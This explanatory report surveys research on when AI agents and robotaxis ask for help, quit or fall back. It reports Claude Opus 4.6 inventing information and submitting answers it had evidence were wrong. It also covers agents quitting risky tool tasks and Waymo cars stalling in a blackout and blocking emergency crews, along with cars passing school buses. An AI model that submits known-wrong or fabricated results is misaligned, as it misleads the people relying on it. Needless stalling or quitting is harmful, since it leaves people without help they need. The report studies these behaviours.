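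Claude Opus 4.6 detected problems more often but did not always act on them. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as other models. It sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. The researchers judged that in 20 of its database failures it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information while the ask_human tool was available. In 8 of those, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

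Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions, averaging 6.6 per database task when there were about four gaps to find. Access to a human seems to have reduced both stalling and wrong queries in its tool-use failures, with stalling falling from 28 cases to 3 and wrong queries from 19 to 14. Trinh and colleagues report that access moved the model from stalling to running wrong queries, but this describes the shares of failures, not the counts.

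### Training a model to ask better questions

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B. The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Asking a question increases the reward on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. This incentive is sensible for a model that asks too little, but a busy colleague might prefer a higher threshold.

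The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Each version also improved on the other kind of task, though by less. Training did not reward the model for solving tasks, so the higher success rate suggests that better questions helped it solve them.

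Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The transfer to code supports this, since tricks specific to databases would not help there. However, the same simulated human answered questions in both kinds of task, and annotators created the gaps under the same rules, so the model may have partly learned what that human accepts.

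### When the answer comes too late

HiL-Bench gives an agent the same credit for a question no matter when it asks, but a late answer may arrive after the agent has done most of the work wrongly. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at set points. They defined each point as a percentage of the steps the agent normally takes with full instructions. They disabled asking, so the timing did not depend on the agent.

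The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. The tool tasks take 6 to 20 steps, and the coding tasks take up to 121.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input data, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
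| Goal, coding tasks | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input data, coding tasks | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool tasks, an agent that learned the goal at the 10% mark did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. The same information was useless by the 70% mark. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than none at all, but the coding results contradict this, since even information given at the 90% mark helped. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In the last row, agents did better with information at the 10% mark than with full instructions, which is probably chance.

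Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Results from the tool tasks suggest that GPT-5.2 and Claude asked too late for clarifying the goal to help, but those results may not apply to the office tasks, where agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions and supplying the goal early made no clear difference.

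### Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

An early question is still a waste if no answer would change what the agent does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this idea into a method called REVOIR. The agent asks only if

V_ask > V_act

V_ask is the expected value of acting after the user's answer, minus a penalty for the question and answer. V_act is the expected value of acting now. If the user can correct the agent afterwards, V_act also includes the expected value of acting again after a correction, minus a penalty for that correction.

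REVOIR estimates these values with a language model:

1. List several things the user might mean, and weight each one by how well it fits the conversation.
2. Propose some questions, and simulate the user's answer to each under the different meanings.
3. Update the weights after each simulated answer, and score the action the agent would then take.
4. Compare the best question with the best immediate action.

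Suppose "quarterly report" has a 70% chance of meaning calendar quarters and a 30% chance of meaning fiscal quarters. The right report is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so acting now is worth 0.7. If asking a question subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so the agent asks. If the user can correct a wrong report and the correction subtracts 0.2, acting now is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so the agent goes ahead. But if sending the wrong report also did permanent damage of 2, acting now would be worth only 0.34, so the agent should ask.

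In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. Another research group's model, trained to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. More general reasoning was no substitute, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings.

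Like KWIK learners, REVOIR can be confidently wrong if the truth is not among its candidates. If every meaning on its list involves calendar quarters, the agent assigns no value to a question about quarters and does not ask it. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. In the cooking tasks it asked all its questions before acting, which would not work for gaps that an agent discovers partway through a task.

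### Questions that miss the omission

Newer models still ask poorly targeted questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or booking a trip. A language model played 44 users, who rephrased the original instructions and often left out requirements. The average task score, which mostly reflects the share of requirements met, fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rephrased ones.

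Most omissions occurred in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of the rephrased requests for these tasks, including those with nothing missing. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in 11.8%, and each of the other models asked in less than 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

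Requiring an agent to ask questions does not solve this. When the researchers made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its score on rephrased requests changed from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On tasks that involved taking an action, its score with the original, complete instructions fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated users answered its needless questions by inventing conditions, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed them.

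Asking better questions could also recover only part of the lost points. Among the cases where rephrasing lowered the score, 17.1% lost points only because of requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user asked for and still got something wrong. In another 11.2%, the agent correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review, and the benchmark counted this as a failure.

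Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested more directly whether agents can tell which facts matter. In 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, an optimisation program identified which missing facts would change the best plan. The four models uncovered 39% to 52% of those facts and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not change the plan.

The study also compared simulated users with 19 real people. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The simulated human in HiL-Bench supplies the exact missing fact whenever it recognises a relevant question, so the benchmark probably overstates how much such a question would help with a real colleague.

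### Quitting when tools can do damage

Gaps in the instructions matter more when the agent controls a bank account or a door lock. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools and their effects. The requests are well-meant but incomplete, and the simulator makes trouble more likely. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

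The researchers compared three prompts. One did not mention quitting, and another told the agent it could quit at any time. The third and most precise prompt told it to quit if every available action might cause harm, or if it lacked the information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or if it could safely gather more information first. An agent that quit could end with a question to the user, such as which Bitcoin address to use.

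A language model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The precise prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The table shows how much the effect of the precise prompt varied.

| Model | Safety: no quit prompt | Safety: precise prompt | Helpfulness: no quit prompt | Helpfulness: precise prompt | Tasks quit |
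|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The small average loss in helpfulness came from the six proprietary models, which lost about 0.10 points but became 0.64 points safer. The six open models became slightly more helpful but gained only 0.15 points in safety. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most tasks with almost no loss in helpfulness, partly because it had scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

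The experiment lacks an important control, a prompt that urges caution without mentioning quitting. Plaut, who supervised the experiment, points out that the precise prompt both allows the agent to quit and tells it to think about safety. Urging caution alone might have worked just as well, and Plaut plans to test this. The study also used tasks designed to be risky, so it does not show how often the same prompt would make an agent quit ordinary, harmless tasks.

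An agent needs some idea of which tasks it will fail in order to quit selectively. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that recent models' confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier models' did, but that they have not consistently become better at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they won't.

The safety score also treats stopping as a safe default. It rates only the risk of the tool calls an agent makes, so an agent that quits before making any gets full marks. That is reasonable for the Bitcoin transfer, because the money stays where it is. But ToolEmu also simulates an emergency dispatch system, and an agent that quit before sending an ambulance would get full marks too.

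## Observations of deployed robotaxis and coding agents

Some robotaxis and coding agents now ask for help or fall back on a default. The driverless taxis on American roads combine hand-written rules with parts trained on data, so they are not pure reinforcement learning agents like those in the theorems. But like those agents, they meet situations unlike their training and have to act, ask for help or stop.

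### How a robotaxi asks and falls back

Waymo employs remote assistants to answer questions from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. When a car is unsure, it sends a specific question and can use or reject the assistant's advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Like the simulated human in HiL-Bench, the assistants supply information and leave the task to the agent.

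A car also needs something to do if no answer comes. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that, according to several companies, a car that can't reach its remote staff in time is often designed to enter a *minimal risk condition*, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. The engineering body SAE International defines this in J3016, its standard on driving automation, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The standard allows the car to stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane.

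Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard for the stop. Under SAE's scheme, a level 4 car can handle its own fallback, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith would call a car level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice. If it just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car depends on someone answering.

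### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

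The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars idled in the road while waiting for a reply. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts describe over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the same car could have stopped more than once.

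The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

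Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. At least some of the cars therefore had a better option than waiting in traffic, although others were boxed in. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would have had to release them in the right order.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach anyone. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Smith suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could also have made the delays escalate. Waymo has since introduced a triage system for operational problems, which suggests that sorting was at least part of the difficulty.

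### Does asking for help scale?

Plaut argues for asking for help on the grounds that one person can oversee many agents if each asks only when it needs to, but many agents may need help at once. The theorems limit the total number of questions an agent asks and assume that the mentor answers immediately. They do not cover the case where a thousand agents share a mentor and all have the same question.

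A simple queue with illustrative numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so the assistants can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each moving car asks for help once every 50 minutes. That produces about 20 requests a minute, and few cars have to queue.

In a blackout, each moving car asks for help once every 10 minutes. About 100 requests arrive in the first minute, but the assistants can answer only 40 a minute. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are still moving, because they send 40 requests a minute. The other 600 are stopped, each for about 15 minutes.

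| Situation | Requests per minute if all cars are moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 20 assistants | 20 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout, 20 assistants | 100 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout, 40 assistants | 100 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Blackout, 20 assistants, cars ask a quarter as often | 25 | 12 | 30 seconds |

The number of requests rises fivefold in the blackout, but the number of stopped cars rises sixtyfold. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will therefore have far too few people when a single cause affects the whole fleet. Unfamiliar situations often have a common cause, and cars that run the same software are likely to become unsure about the same things.

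Waymo's main remedy resembles the last row. It now gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Asking fewer questions shortens the queue but also reduces the number of checks, and Waymo has not published how many mistakes the confirmations used to prevent. The company also told the city's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no figure for the extra staff, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026).

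A fleet could also reuse answers, as the agent in the no-regret theorem does. If an assistant confirms that a signal is dark, other cars approaching the same junction do not need to ask about it. Each car would still have to judge the traffic for itself, so sharing answers would reduce the questions but not eliminate them.

The blackout is good evidence against relying on help alone, but weaker evidence against asking for help, because most crossings went ahead and the worst consequences came from where the cars waited. A car that pulled over before joining the queue could have waited 15 minutes without blocking an ambulance.

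A robotaxi can wait safely only as long as its battery lasts. During San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, several Waymo cars stuck in gridlock ran out of battery while idling, and crews had to tow them, according to Silicon Canals.

### When the fallback manoeuvre does the harm

Pulling over would have helped in the blackout, but it injured someone in an earlier accident in the same city. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath the car. It then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling out of traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping. She survived with serious injuries.

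Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits. According to a later California Assembly paper, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

The manoeuvre was a reasonable default, because a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor bump may cause another crash. It did harm because the car's information about its situation was wrong. The F-16's automatic recovery system does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed, but the Cruise car had no indication of an error. Requiring a person's approval before the car moved again might have prevented the dragging. The same kind of check jammed Waymo's fleet two years later, which is a reason to reserve it for rare events, such as collisions, where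 a mistake could cause serious harm.

### Too little caution

Stalled cars are a problem of excess caution, but Waymo's filings with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mostly describe too little caution. In May 2026, for example, Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane they may be unable to cross.

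A rule meant to keep a car from blocking traffic can also make it move when it should stay stopped. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how they predict what other road users will do, and the software began to class some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these cars then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By mid-November 2025 it had changed the software in all 3,067 cars so that staying still for a school bus took priority.

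In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In at least one case, the car did request help. It had stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that six vehicles passed the bus in all. There was no crash.

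Every company in Senator Markey's survey had said its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but this car followed such advice. Under the theorems, the error would be the mentor's rather than the agent's. The theorems are useful only if the mentor is almost always right, and a busy assistant who looks at a video feed and answers within seconds may not be.

### Closed freeway lanes

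Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first 13 events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), an account of the November recall, describes the later ones.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries past closure signs in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo improved its handling of closures |
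| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, then a software update in June |
| 25 June | | Waymo began to resume freeway service |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries | |
| 9 November | Three more entries | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

According to the July filing, the car may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better detection would fix only the first problem. The second is an error in ranking dangers, and designers have to get that ranking right whenever no option satisfies every rule. The June update addressed both problems. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and made remote staff better able to help.

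There were 13 recorded events before the update and 11 in October and November. The number of miles the cars drove on freeways in each period is missing, so it is unclear whether the update lowered the rate of events.

In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California police sometimes create these roadblocks by weaving a patrol car across the lanes of a freeway to slow all the traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when first encountering one, but slowing down and staying behind the officer anyway. Hogan needed no specific rule to respond cautiously to an unfamiliar situation.

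California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city where it operates, although the department's order covered only California. On 19 November the company filed two recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed lanes has no permanent remedy yet, so the cars remain off freeways. Waymo says that the events behind that recall caused no collisions or injuries.

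The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. A car had followed a police officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software to fix this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Leaving the freeways is a fallback for the whole fleet. It resembles Liaw and Plaut's algorithm, in which the agent abstains on every input outside a trusted region. Waymo loses some business this way, but the fallback is fairly safe because the cars can use other roads, an option that a car already between the cones doesn't have.

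### What regulators now demand

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a pattern of interference with emergency crews. The letter describes both kinds of error. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", told the developers to focus on fixing it, and summoned them to meetings by the end of the month.

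The letter also rejects a common defence, stating that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" A developer can be sure that its cars will meet fire engines, even though it can't anticipate every situation. It should therefore train the cars on emergency scenes, even if they also have a general rule for unfamiliar situations.

State rules are more specific. Regulations California approved in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and the company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Such an order would have helped in the blackout only if the cars could still move. A San Francisco fire chief told the city's supervisors that remote staff sometimes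 cannot move a stalled car even after firefighters reach them.

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Under Senate Bill 2807, which Texas passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to run a commercial service without human drivers. It has to certify that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The protection given by the certification requirement depends on whether stopping in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition.

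### What the companies leave out

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars need help. By Waymo's own figures, it has 70 assistants on duty around the clock and about 400,000 rides a week, so its staff can spend at most 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. The true average could be much lower, and it would not show the largest number of cars waiting for help at once.

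Waymo also gave only partial information about the blackout. In January 2026 it had not given the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By the March hearing it had supplied data on stoppages, but it declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledged in a filing to the state that the city's records cannot fully show the effect on emergency services. Cruise did not mention in its first reports on the 2023 accident that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay a federal penalty of $1.5 million.

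Recall reports are more reliable than blog posts because the law requires them, but the companies write both. Recall reports also describe only failures, so they don't include cases where a car correctly stopped for a flooded road.

Waymo reports 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that figure is right, it covers the whole system and does not isolate the effect of asking for help or falling back. To measure that effect, the company would have to run similar cars with different rules for asking under the same conditions. There was no such comparison during the blackout, so nobody knows whether a fleet without confirmation checks would have kept the streets clear or hit someone.

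### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Stopping is an easier default for a coding agent than for a car, because it usually doesn't block anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification with how often the user interrupted it. A Claude model first classified about 500,000 interactive sessions by the difficulty of the user's goal.

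Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

The researchers see this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. Task length could be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. If complex tasks take more steps, a coding agent with a fixed chance of asking at each step would ask more often on them, as the randomly asking agent did in CoinRun's longer levels.

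The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic grouped them as follows, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% |

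Only the 11% of cases in the last row clearly resemble hesitation before a possibly harmful step. In the 13% where the agent wanted clarification, it had noticed the kind of gap that HiL-Bench deliberately puts in its tasks. An agent without a password has little choice but to stop, so those cases are weak evidence of caution.

Anthropic warns against overstating the result. Some of the stops may be badly timed and some of the questions needless, and product features such as Plan Mode could influence how often the agent asks. The reasons people gave for interrupting suggest that the agent also misses some occasions to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, some of which an earlier question might have brought out. HiL-Bench can measure missed questions because its researchers know where the gaps are, but nobody has marked the gaps in real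 sessions.

The study has no comparison group either. Anthropic did not run the same tasks with an agent that asked more or fewer questions, so the data cannot show whether asking improved the work. The company also chose what to measure and publish, and used its own model to do the classifying. The sessions date from late 2025 and early 2026. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it mainly examines how well people without coding experience can direct the agent.

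Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. This works only if they notice a bad action in time to stop it or can undo it.

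Most actions seem to allow that. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, and we can't tell from an overall rate of asking whether the agents asked before taking them.
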